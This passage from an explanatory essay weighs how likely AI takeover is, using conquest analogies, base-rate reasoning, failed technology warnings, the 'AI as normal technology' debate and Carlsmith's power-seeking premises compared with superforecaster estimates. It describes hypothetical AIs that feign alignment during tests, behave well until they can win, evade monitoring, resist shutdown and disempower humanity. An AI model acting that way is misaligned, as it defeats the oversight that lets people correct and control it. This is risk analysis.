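**Technology.** The Spaniards had steel, horses and guns, which the Aztecs and Incas did not. Before he read detailed histories, Kokotajlo guessed in *Predictions questions about conquistadors* that armour had mattered most and guns least, though he gave this exact ranking only a 20% chance of being right. Early guns were so slow to reload that the Spaniards fought mostly with swords. In the talk, Kokotajlo says that many of them even swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. The Spaniards were nearly wiped out several times. Afonso and his opponents had more similar weapons, and his ships may have given him a larger advantage.

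**Cunning.** Kokotajlo asks what would have happened if Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and gone home. He doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, and infers that the Spaniards had an advantage besides technology. He guesses that they were better at strategy and diplomacy because they had more experience of conquest. This explanation would matter most for AI, since a very capable system might make up for a lack of experience with intelligence. But much of the evidence comes from the winners. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, describes how Spanish letters and memoirs present the conquest as a just war and infantilise the conquered people. Writers with that aim would tend to make native rulers look naive and Spanish commanders look shrewd.

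**Disease.** Some readers of Kokotajlo's post objected that disease was the main cause of the Aztec and Inca conquests. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520, before Cortés besieged it. An epidemic probably killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac, whose sons then fought a civil war that ended just as Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Afonso's success, and that even a 90% loss of population would have left the Spaniards hugely outnumbered. One critic answered that a society that loses nine in ten people no longer has a working chain of command, so its strength falls by much more than 90%. Kokotajlo at first added the caveat that small forces can win "in times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew it after reading three histories.

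According to a figure given in the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk, native allies made up about 98% of Cortés's army. Many were from Tlaxcala, a state that had long been at war with the Aztecs. From their point of view, a large local coalition overthrew a hated empire with some foreign help. This makes the Spaniards' small numbers less surprising, but the case is still relevant to AI because an AI could also find human allies. Kokotajlo suggests picturing people with AI advisers defeating people without them, after which the advisers turn out to be in charge.

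If disease was the main cause of the conquests of Mexico and Peru, they have little to do with intelligence. If alliances were the main cause, people could reduce the danger by refusing AI's help in fighting each other, whereas the Aztecs' enemies had no reason to refuse Spanish help. The three conquests do show that counting soldiers and money at the start is a poor way to predict who will win.

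### How people chose the cases

Kokotajlo knew about Cortés and Pizarro when he started writing. He predicted that there would be similar stories from the same period, searched the internet for about 20 minutes and found Afonso. This did test his prediction, but not severely, because someone who searches for successful conquerors will find them however many others failed.

When an audience member asked about failed conquests, Kokotajlo estimated that between six and twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. He thought there had probably been failed attempts on India too. The less capable party also sometimes has time to catch up. Japan, which Kokotajlo didn't choose as a case, faced Western powers with much better weapons in the 1850s. It responded by modernising its army and industry, and no Western power conquered it in that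 period.

The three conquests were also connected. Pizarro could learn from Cortés's methods, and both men drew on the same Spanish equipment and military experience. Afonso came from a neighboring country and set out in the same generation. Kokotajlo points to this clustering as evidence that the conquerors weren't merely lucky, and he is right that three such conquests from one corner of Europe call for an explanation. But if they share an explanation, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three about what capable agents do, and we can infer little from them about agents in other circumstances.

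All five cases, counting the apes and the Neanderthals, also differ from AI in that the weaker party didn't design the stronger one. Gorillas' ancestors had no say in what humans became, and the Aztecs had no say in Cortés's training. People do choose how to train AI systems, which data to use and whether to release the result.

A closer precedent in this respect might be domestication, which *The Selfish Machine* contrasts with the picture of AIs competing in the wild. Ngo similarly told Filan that breeders have selected dogs for a long time, and that a dog that took over the world would in some abstract sense do best under that selection, but nobody worries about dogs wanting to. The obvious reply is that dogs aren't clever enough to try. *The Selfish Machine* accepts that superintelligent AIs would be a grave danger if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision. Ngo also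 thinks developers understand their systems much less well than engineers understand aeroplanes, because a training process does most of the designing. People therefore have more influence over AI than gorillas had over humans, though perhaps less than they would need.

### Living alongside a stronger species

Most encounters between unequal species don't end with one of them taking control. In mutualism, for example, both species benefit. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves walk among their young, which would be easy prey. Zoologists suspect that the wolves keep other predators away and that the monkeys help the wolves find rodents. People could probably exterminate honeybees, but have good reason to protect them because bees pollinate crops.

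Other species avoid each other because fighting would do them more harm than good. Swimmers, for example, keep away from jellyfish but don't try to exterminate them. Often the stronger party ignores the weaker one, as humans ignore most plankton.

Some optimists infer that AI and humans would probably settle into one of these arrangements too. Greater ability would make it easier for an AI to destroy humanity, but also to avoid people or trade with them. Katja Grace of AI Impacts asks why humans don't trade with ants, which could do useful jobs in spaces too small for people. A large part of the reason is that humans can't explain the jobs to ants, whereas an AI could explain to people what it wanted.

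That removes one obstacle to trade, but the weaker party must still have something worth buying. Working horses were valuable until people had tractors and lorries, and then their numbers in rich countries fell steeply. An AI might need people for physical work for years, then stop needing them once it had good robots. The stronger party can also kill the weaker through indifference, as farmers do when they clear a rainforest, though they seldom have anything against the animals there.

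*Are We Their Chimps?* offers a reason for hope that doesn't depend on humans being useful to AI. It predicts that a capable AI that has absorbed human knowledge will identify with humans as its precursor, much as people identify somewhat with chimpanzees. That may be right, but chimpanzees are still endangered despite human sympathy for them.

Even a stable and comfortable arrangement may not be what people want. A well-fed house cat may live better than a wild one, and honeybees are in no danger of extinction, but neither has any power over its species' future. If humans permanently ended up in a similar position, that would still be an AI catastrophe. Whether gorillas, which still exist, are a case of coexistence or domination therefore depends on whether one is counting extinctions or losses of control.

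### Turning cases into a number

Someone might still hope to get a rough probability by counting. The standard tool for this is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century. If *n* cases have occurred and *s* of them ended in a certain way, the probability that the next one will end that way too is:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule assumes that a fixed share of all such cases ends that way, that every share from 0% to 100% was equally plausible at the start, and that the cases are independent draws from the same process as the next one. With no cases, it gives a probability of 1/2. Each new case moves that probability towards the share observed so far.

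If we count the apes, the Neanderthals and the three conquests as five cases that all ended in domination, the rule gives (5 + 1) / (5 + 2), or about 86%. Adding five cases that ended in coexistence (geladas and wolves, humans and honeybees, humans and jellyfish, humans and plankton, and humans and their gut bacteria) lowers the result to (5 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 50%.

The estimate depends much more on which cases are included than on whether similar cases are grouped together. Adding a hundred of the thousands of plankton species to the original five cases, each as a separate example of coexistence, lowers the estimate from 86% to about 6%. Adding a hundred species that humans have driven to extinction instead raises it to about 99%. Treating the three conquests as a single case, because they had so much in common, lowers the original figure only to 80%.

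A forecaster could count only past cases that resemble AI, but she would have to decide which resemblances matter. If the cases must involve a large gap in intelligence, humans and plankton qualify but Cortés doesn't. If they must involve competition for the same resources, Cortés qualifies but plankton mostly don't. If the weaker party must have made the stronger one, none of the cases qualifies. Choosing among these criteria requires a theory of why domination happens, and her estimate would then depend mostly on that theory rather than on the number of cases.

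One argument that Russell thinks hardly merits refutation is that machines have never killed millions of people and therefore, by induction, never will. The same caution about induction should apply to anyone who counts past conquests as evidence about AI. Russell doesn't rely on a count himself, because he also describes a mechanism in which a machine pursues an objective that its designers specified incorrectly and resists being switched off.

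The precedents are better suited to refuting claims that something can't happen, since one counterexample is enough. Cortés's victory counts against the claim that a party with few resources can never defeat one with many, even if smallpox and his alliance with Tlaxcala explain much of it. People have brought gorillas close to extinction mostly while pursuing other things, which counts against the claim that AI could harm humanity only if it hated people. Russell likewise claims that an AI catastrophe requires only a highly competent machine and people who can't state their preferences completely and correctly, not emergent consciousness.

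A possibility of this kind can justify a great deal of preparation before anyone agrees on its probability. *AGI safety from first principles* borrows an analogy from Russell in which a message from space announces that aliens will land on Earth within the next century. The message might be a hoax and the aliens might be friendly, but it would be foolish not to prepare. Ngo warns against extending the analogy to a risk far below 1%. If the chance of AI catastrophe were that small, he thinks, the arguments for it would probably contain some basic confusion, which researchers should clear up first.

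## Do failed warnings about technology support the opposite presumption?

People have often predicted that a new technology would bring disaster, but humanity has so far survived all its inventions and kept its power over its own future. A sceptic can argue from this record that most warnings of technological disaster turn out to be false or exaggerated, that the warning about AI is one more of them, and that people should therefore presume AI will be manageable unless someone gives a specific reason to think it is different.

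The presumption is more convincing if we can explain why the record is so good. New technologies usually start out weak and rare, so the first accidents are small and people learn from them. Companies lose money when their products hurt customers, and governments often step in when companies don't care. Alarms are also easy to raise, and newspapers, rival businesses and anyone selling a remedy can profit from them. If all this holds for AI, a forecaster has good reason to expect the record to continue.

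### Moral panics

Marc Andreessen relies on this history in *Why AI will save the world* (2023). He writes that every new technology that matters has set off a "moral panic" in which people become convinced it will destroy the world, society, or both. His examples include electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet. He grants that many technologies have had bad outcomes, and that these were often the same technologies that did enormous good. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes, he also accepts that a panic may start from a legitimate concern and inflate it into hysteria.

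If he is right that every important technology sets off a panic, then a panic about AI was bound to come whether or not AI is dangerous. The likelihood ratio, which measures how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind, is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Here both probabilities are 100%, so the ratio is 1 and the panic is no evidence either way. Similarly, a smoke alarm that goes off every morning doesn't show whether the house is on fire. In Pollock's terms, the history of panics undercuts the warnings about AI without rebutting them.

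To rebut warnings about AI, Andreessen needs a second premise, that past technologies turned out well and AI resembles them. Andreessen (2023) describes AI as "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology". People do legally own and control today's commercial AI products, but the dispute is about whether they would stay in control of much more capable systems. The history of electric lighting would do little to reassure someone who doubts that.

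### Four warnings and what became of them

A good record is also less reassuring if people had to work hard for it. Lists of failed predictions seldom separate disasters that were never going to happen from disasters that people prevented.

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg put off the experiment, and in 1974 he and other leading scientists asked researchers everywhere to pause several kinds of work. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the following year and agreed to restart most of it, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. American health officials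 relaxed the rules as researchers learned more.

No known epidemic has come from recombinant DNA experiments, and bacteria with added human genes now make insulin for people with diabetes. Laboratory strains turned out to survive poorly outside the laboratory, so the original fear was probably mistaken. This is a good example for the sceptic, although Berg and his colleagues had warned only of a possible hazard, and they lifted most of the pause within a year.

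The second warning came from President John F. Kennedy, who said in March 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four countries had them when he spoke and nine have them today, so his warning partly came true, but he overestimated how far the weapons would spread. Several countries that could have built them chose not to, and South Africa dismantled the six it had.

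Kennedy was describing what might happen if diplomacy failed, and governments then put great effort into making it succeed. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, lists these efforts, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, an international inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the burden of these efforts as a reason not to treat AI the same way, but the efforts are also a reason not to count Kennedy's warning as a false alarm. Some countries would have gone without the bomb anyway, because it was expensive or because an ally protected them, and nobody can say exactly how many. The larger fear, nuclear war, has no deadline, so it can't yet count as a failed prediction.

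The Y2K bug is harder to classify. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Predictions ranged from wrong bills to the collapse of banking and power supplies. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and the new year passed with only scattered faults. In one of the worse faults, a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them were told the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

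Engineers could make programs fail by setting a computer's clock forward, so the Y2K bug was real and the repairs prevented some failures. But Italy and South Korea, which prepared much less than the United States, also had few serious problems. A commenter on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, recalls expecting at least some damage from the roughly half of small businesses that had done nothing, and is still not sure why there was so little. Another commenter suggests that many of these businesses used standard software that the suppliers had already fixed. The experts were right that the programs needed fixing, but the predicted collapse probably would not have happened even if the world had prepared less.

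Ozone depletion is the clearest case of a correct warning. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which nobody had predicted. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and later tightened the limits until production almost stopped. The ozone layer is slowly recovering. In a NASA simulation of a world without these controls, about two-thirds of global ozone had disappeared by 2065.

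Only one of the four warnings, the one about recombinant DNA, looks mostly mistaken. But acting on a warning can also do harm. In the 1990s the American government argued that strong encryption would help criminals hide their messages. It restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Kapoor and Narayanan recount that courts and officials later removed these restrictions, and that encryption then became the basis of online banking and shopping. Criminals do use encryption, but a government that had acted fully on the warning would have made everyone else less safe.

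People's memories of such episodes may exaggerate how often warnings fail. Another commenter on Astral Codex Ten complains that people remember successful prevention as expert error, and that climate change deniers cite Y2K and the ozone layer as disasters that experts wrongly predicted. Anyone who collects failed predictions from memory will therefore tend to include some that failed because people acted on them.

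If predicted disasters didn't happen partly because people worked to prevent them, the record supports expecting AI to go well if people make a similar effort. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen without that effort. So if a presumption that AI will go well persuaded people to ignore the warnings, the record would support that presumption less.

### Coffee and mass death

In *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024), Alexander responded to people who cite past panics to suggest that fears about AI will one day look equally silly. The title refers to the kings and other authorities who tried to ban coffee as a danger to society. Alexander objected that people have also worried about things that did happen, so the coffee story alone can't show whether fears about AI will come true.

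He considers several readings of the argument. It might show only that alarmed people can be wrong. One example is enough to show that, but nobody denies it. Or it might be a clumsy way of saying that most technologies don't go wrong. That would be a real reason for optimism, but supporting it would require a fair sample of technologies, including leaded petrol and asbestos as well as coffee.

Alexander also points out that many prophecies of mass death have come true, including those about the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS. A commenter replied on behalf of a sceptical acquaintance that nobody predicted any of these far enough ahead. It is fair to count only early predictions, since it is easier to foresee a war a year before it starts than the effects of a technology that doesn't exist yet. But this also excludes many of the false alarms. Most of the people who worried about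 coffee, for example, did so when it was already being drunk around them.

A better version of the sceptic's argument is based on who is giving the warning. One commenter suggests that threats are usually false when the people describing them stand to gain from being believed. AI companies might gain if talk of enormous power attracts investors or if strict rules keep out smaller rivals. Another commenter thinks the history of panics can explain alarm among powerful people who know little about the technology, but not the concern of AI researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. On this view, the closest parallel is the Manhattan Project scientists who warned about the nuclear weapons they had helped to build.

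Expertise makes a difference. A king who banned coffee knew no more about its effects than his subjects did, but Molina and Rowland had done the calculations. However, an expert on how AI works isn't necessarily an expert on how governments and companies will respond to it, and AI experts disagree about the danger.

### Twenty false alarms

How low an estimate can the record justify? Suppose that a sceptic finds twenty past warnings of human extinction or permanent loss of power, none of which came true. The rule of succession, which gave 86% for the five cases of domination, puts the chance that the next warning comes true at:

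(0 + 1) / (20 + 2) = 1/22, or about 4.5%

This 4.5% is close to the 5% that Carlsmith first reached by multiplying his six premises, and few people would board an aeroplane with a 4.5% chance of crashing. Twenty false warnings are too few to rule out a substantial risk. If one such warning in ten were correct, there would still be a 12% chance of twenty false alarms in a row (0.9^20). If one in twenty were correct, the chance would be 36%.

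The list would have to be much longer to bring the estimate low enough for most people to ignore. By the same rule, it takes 98 false alarms to reach 1%, and 998 to reach 0.1%. Hundreds of worries about new technology are easy to find, but few concerned the end of humanity. Electric lighting, for example, frightened some people, but hardly any expected it to kill everyone. The count also shrinks if the sceptic leaves out warnings that people acted on. If only eight of her twenty remain, the estimate rises to 10%.

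She could object that with no cases at all, the rule would put the chance of catastrophe at 50%. She might reasonably think that the chance of any particular invention ending humanity was tiny to begin with. Suppose she starts at 1%, with as much confidence as if she had already seen 98 false alarms. The twenty false alarms on her list then lower her estimate only to 1/120, or about 0.8%. Her estimate is low almost entirely because she started low. She would need to defend that starting point with an argument about AI or about technology in general, and the list of failed predictions adds very little support for it.

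### Nobody would be left to count an extinction

Another reason to be careful with a record that contains no extinctions is that nobody would be around to compile it if a technology had killed everyone. People who look back will therefore always find that humanity has survived, however lucky it was. Philosophers call this an observer selection effect.

The effect can change the estimate considerably. Suppose two possibilities are equally likely. Either new technologies never threaten humanity, or each important one has a 10% chance of causing extinction. Humanity has survived twenty important technologies so far. In the dangerous case, the chance of surviving them all was only 12%. If survival counts as ordinary evidence, the probability of the dangerous case falls from 50% to about 11%, and the risk from the next technology is about 1.1%. If survival doesn't count as evidence, because nobody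 could have observed anything else, the probability of the dangerous case stays at 50% and the risk is 5%.

Philosophers disagree about which treatment is right. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who is still alive after fifty expert marksmen fire at him. The prisoner couldn't have observed his own death, but he should still suspect that they missed on purpose. By the same reasoning, people who have survived many dangerous-looking technologies have some reason to think that those technologies were less dangerous than they looked. Other philosophers reply that the prisoner knew he existed before the shots, whereas later generations would never have been born if humanity had died out.

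The sceptic can avoid much of this dispute by counting smaller disasters. If new technologies often came close to destroying humanity, some should have killed a tenth of the world's population and left plenty of survivors to write about it. No industrial accident has come near that. The 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, probably the deadliest, killed thousands. People could also survive and record a permanent loss of humanity's power, so the selection effect doesn't explain why there are no past cases of it.

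This reply is good for dangers that come in many sizes, such as wars and epidemics, but weaker for those that tend to be all or nothing. In Cotra's story about Alex, the AI behaves well until it can win, so there might be few medium-sized disasters before the large one. Weaker systems might still make clumsy attempts that people could notice, but we would learn very little about the risk from such an AI by counting past chemical leaks and reactor accidents.

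### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the most developed case for treating AI like earlier technologies, and it doesn't rely on failed predictions. They compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect it to transform society, but over decades. After a better method is invented, companies have to turn it into useful products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work.

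Electric power is their main precedent. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little to raise productivity. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned whole factories around production lines. The need for safety slows progress further. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because they had to learn on real roads, where mistakes can kill.

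Narayanan and Kapoor assume that AI will follow patterns like these "in the absence of specific evidence to the contrary". This is also a default presumption, though it mainly concerns how fast people adopt a technology. They don't use history to calculate a probability of catastrophe. They think AI risk has no useful reference class, so they would presumably reject both the 4.5% from failed warnings and the 86% from past domination.

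In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explain that their arguments about the economy and about safety are largely separate, so a reader can accept one without the other. On safety, they argue that people can keep control of AI without making its goals perfect. Developers can give a system access only to what it needs for its task, monitor what it does, and build in automatic cut-outs. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop very capable systems from acquiring power, whereas much of the literature on superintelligence assumes that they will acquire it and tries to give them good goals. In the terms of the second-species argument, they propose effective oversight as the safeguard, and they think it doesn't look particularly hard to achieve.

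Narayanan and Kapoor also expect dangerous systems to fail before anyone trusts them with much. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its makers will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone puts a similar system in charge of a factory. This works well against a system that is too literal or too stupid to behave, but less well against one that understands the test and behaves until it has more power. They regard that kind of deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to catch it. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether those methods would keep working on systems more capable than their overseers.

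Slow adoption may not help much in that case either. In Cotra's story, the dangerous copies of Alex do research inside the company that built them, so the danger doesn't depend on hospitals or banks adopting AI. Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar concession about misuse in their later essay. They write that attackers can do harm without waiting for organisations to change, so this danger depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. They add that they don't expect the transition to be smooth by default.

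*AI is not normal technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor wrongly infer that AI is continuous with past technologies from the claim that its effects will arrive gradually. They deny sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones, and say they only propose treating AI as people treat other powerful general-purpose technologies. But the criticism would apply to anyone who made that inference. People could lose control of their economy and politics to AI over forty years as well as over four, so gradual change alone doesn't show that they will keep it.

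In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Alexander disputes other parts of Narayanan and Kapoor's view, including that adoption will be slow and that control would be enough without good goals. He also objects to classing catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk and giving such risks low priority. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if its true level might turn out to be zero, and give the example of the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers thought it had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements ruled out an impact. Narayanan and Kapoor favour spending more to find out whether such risks are real. But the asteroid's arrival date was fixed and years away, whereas companies might build a dangerous AI before researchers found out whether it was dangerous.

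### Which past cases does AI resemble?

The choice between the two records matters more than the exact count in either. Suppose someone is 80% confident that AI will behave like past technologies, with the 4.5% risk from failed warnings, and 20% confident that it will behave like past rival agents, with the 86% from the hand-picked cases of domination. Her overall estimate is:

0.8 × 0.045 + 0.2 × 0.86 = 0.21

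More than four-fifths of that 21% comes from the possibility she considers less likely. Adding dozens of failed predictions to the first list would hardly change the total, whereas lowering her 20% to 5% would reduce it to about 9%. Both inputs are too shaky for a serious forecast, but the calculation shows that she should look for evidence about what kept past technologies under control and whether the same things would work on AI.

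The most important difference is probably whether the threat works against the people trying to control it. CFCs and programs with the Y2K bug didn't try to evade detection, whereas Cortés changed his plans when his enemies changed theirs. An AI that pursues its own goals, notices when people are watching and looks for ways around restrictions would resemble Cortés in this respect, whatever it was made of. If AI remains a tool with no such tendencies, its intelligence alone gives little reason to compare it with a conqueror.

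It also matters whether people can correct their mistakes. Asilomar worked partly because researchers could begin with weak bacteria and loosen the rules as they learned. AI developers can also test small systems before large ones, but those tests will help only if the large systems fail in similar ways and the first serious failure leaves people able to respond.

People must also be able to trace harm to its source. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast self-driving cars with social media. Cruise, a robotaxi company that took more risks than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. With social media, nobody could prove how much harm the recommendation algorithms did, and market pressure and regulators were much less effective. So even the history of ordinary technology contains two different precedents for AI.

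These features can vary from one AI system to another, even between systems sold by the same company. A program that reads X-rays for a doctor has no goals outside its task, and a hospital can compare its answers with what surgeons later find. The history of medical devices is a good guide to such a program. A system that runs a company's research for months, directs thousands of copies of itself and knows more about the work than its supervisors would have much more in common with past rival agents.

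## How is a probability chain built, and what do published chains conclude?

Counting past cases gave 86% with one list and 4.5% with another, mostly because the two lists reflect different assumptions about what AI will be like. A probability chain states such assumptions as separate premises, so people can assign a probability to each. The six-premise argument in Carlsmith's 2021 report is a useful example because more than thirty other people have since given their own probabilities for it.

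### The AI systems in question

The argument concerns AI systems with three properties, which Carlsmith shortens to "APS". A system has *advanced capability* if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. It has *agentic planning* if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans to achieve objectives. It has *strategic awareness* if that model is reasonably accurate about what the system could achieve by gaining power over people and its surroundings.

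In his March 2022 talk, *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, Carlsmith explains why he needs all three properties. Advanced capability makes a system powerful enough to be dangerous, and the other two let it work out that power would be useful and act on that. A program that designs drugs better than any chemist might have only the capability. A chess program plans, but it has no model of the world beyond the board, so it can't work out that controlling the electricity supply would let it play more games. An APS system could fall well short of superintelligence, because it doesn't have to outperform people at everything.

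Carlsmith also separates bad aims from incompetence. In the talk, he compares an employee who gives a poor presentation with one who cleverly steals the company's money, and only the second is misaligned. The report calls a system "practically PS-aligned" (PS stands for power-seeking) if its objectives never lead it to seek power in unintended ways in the situations it actually encounters. This definition includes a system that would empty a bank if given the passwords but is never given them.

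### Six premises

Every premise has a deadline of 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

Carlsmith starts with timelines, giving a 65% chance that building APS systems will become possible and affordable. This is his own forecast, which draws on research by his colleagues at Open Philanthropy and on expert opinion. He doesn't argue for it at length in the report, and he encourages readers with different forecasts to use their own.

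He then gives an 80% chance that there will be strong incentives to build such systems. People want AI to run companies and act as personal assistants, and this work seems to require planning and a good understanding of the world. Most of the other 20% covers the possibility that it doesn't, since collections of specialised programs, none of which plans in the relevant sense, might do the same jobs.

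Carlsmith gives a 40% probability to the premise that practically PS-aligned systems will be much harder to build than systems that aren't aligned but still look attractive to use. Alignment could be hard because developers choose among systems by how well they behave, without directly controlling or understanding their objectives. He compares this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who want food, sex and status, and who use condoms. He doesn't go above 40% because developers can also limit what a system is able to do, control the situations it encounters and test it before release. A system could pass the tests by pretending to be aligned, but he considers this a fairly specific behaviour that developers will probably be looking for.

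Carlsmith gives the next premise, high-impact failures, a probability of 65%. It says that some of the deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together do more than a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. If the earlier premises are true, many companies will be tempted to use dangerous systems, and Carlsmith expects the less responsible ones to give in and put pressure on the rest. He is pessimistic about international agreements, partly because scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and governments still haven't solved climate change. However, smaller failures would probably come first and serve as warnings, and companies have strong reasons to avoid a mistake on this scale.

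Carlsmith gives a 40% chance that the power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. This doesn't require one AI to rule the world, just as no single human rules the chimpanzees. He thinks the situation would look dire once AI systems had done a trillion dollars of damage, but they would still be far from disempowering humanity. A system that was good at hacking would face the computer security of its own time, and its opponents might have well-behaved AI to help them. A frightening enough incident could also change policy quickly, as when the United States and other countries cut back on nuclear power after several accidents.

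The last premise is that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gives it 95% and says he hasn't thought about it very much. The premise would be false if, for example, the AI systems created a good future by themselves.

Multiplying these numbers one at a time gives 65%, 52%, 21%, 14%, 5.4% and 5.1%, which he rounds to about 5%. Each intermediate product is also a forecast. Anyone who accepts his first four numbers should assign a probability of about 14% to all four premises coming true, with AI systems doing a trillion dollars of damage by 2070.

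### How firm is the 5%?

Carlsmith calls his numbers unstable and asks readers to treat them as tentative. His central estimate varies between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he has in mind. He gets about 0.1% with low-end probabilities for the premises and about 40% with high-end ones.

Such a wide range doesn't require extreme views about any single premise. In two invented examples, probabilities of 40%, 50%, 15%, 30%, 15% and 80% multiply to about 0.1%, while 85%, 95%, 75%, 85%, 75% and 98% multiply to 38%. The second result is about 350 times the first, though no premise goes from nearly impossible to nearly certain. Moving every premise in the same direction exaggerates the uncertainty if the errors are unrelated. Carlsmith got a somewhat narrower range by drawing values for the premises at random, though he notes that this misses some of the correlations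 between them.

When he raised his estimate above 10% in May 2022, he gave no new figures for the separate premises. Even complete certainty about timelines and incentives would raise the original product only to 9.9%, so he had probably also become more worried about a later premise, or about routes to catastrophe outside the chain. His 2023 paper *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI (shorter version)*, written for the Oxford University Press collection *Essays on Longtermism*, also gives more than 10%, though for a slightly different outcome. In October 2023, after seeing other people's estimates, he wrote that he had become somewhat more sceptical of his own view, but he gave no new number.

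### What did superforecasters conclude?

Those other estimates came from superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, funded the project through a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of them with expertise in AI, independently estimated the six premises. They then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined in, and everyone could revise their numbers until May 2023. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) compares the final medians with Carlsmith's own estimates from 2021.

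| Premise, given the ones above it | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters' median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: APS systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty: safe ones are much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures: power-seeking does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
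| Disempowerment: nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe: this is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six numbers | about 5% | about 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | about 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises and lower probabilities to the last three. These differences mostly cancel out up to the point of trillion-dollar damage, where their medians multiply to about 10% and his numbers to 14%. Almost all of the gap between the final estimates comes from the later premises. Carlsmith thinks that AI systems which have done that much damage have a 40% chance of going on to disempower humanity, while the superforecasters put it at 5%. With his numbers for disempowerment and catastrophe, their medians would multiply to about 4%.

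The disagreement about the last premise may have little to do with forecasting. Carlsmith considers that premise largely a question of philosophy and ethics, and is less inclined to defer to superforecasters about it. Without it, his product is 5.4% and the superforecasters' is 0.5%, so a roughly tenfold gap remains.

The superforecasters' overall estimate is also about five times the product of their median estimates for each premise. The two can differ even if every forecaster multiplies correctly. Suppose one person gives two premises 10% and 90%, a second gives them 90% and 10%, and a third gives both 10%. Their totals are 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%, but the median for each premise is 10%, and those multiply to 1%. The product can also be higher than the median overall estimate. In the first round, when the 21 superforecasters worked alone, their medians multiplied to about 0.9%,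 while their median overall estimate was 0.3%. Their final overall estimate of 1% is therefore the better summary of what they believed in the end, and the medians for each premise are useful mainly for showing where they differ from Carlsmith.

Estimates can also vary widely around a median. In the first round, estimates for high-impact failures ranged from 0.001% to 100%, even though the forecasters all had good prediction records and had read the same report.

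Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' numbers. He didn't find the written reviews very persuasive, he already knew that many thoughtful people worried less than he did, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on questions about the distant future. Superforecasters usually earn that title by predicting events over months or a few years, and nobody can yet score a forecast for 2070. Carlsmith's reasons for making only a small change are reasonable. He grants that he should move at least a little, since higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more confident.

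### Dung's five premises

The philosopher Leonard Dung published a similar argument in 2024, but for a bolder conclusion. He argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, where disempowerment means that humanity can no longer determine its own future. He counts extinction as one form of this and thinks it the most likely. His premises are:

1. By 2100, humanity will be capable of building AI that is capable of permanently disempowering it.
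2. If humanity is capable of building such AI by then, someone will build it.
3. If someone builds such AI, some of it will be misaligned.
4. If some of it is misaligned, some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity.
5. If such AI tries, it will succeed by 2100.

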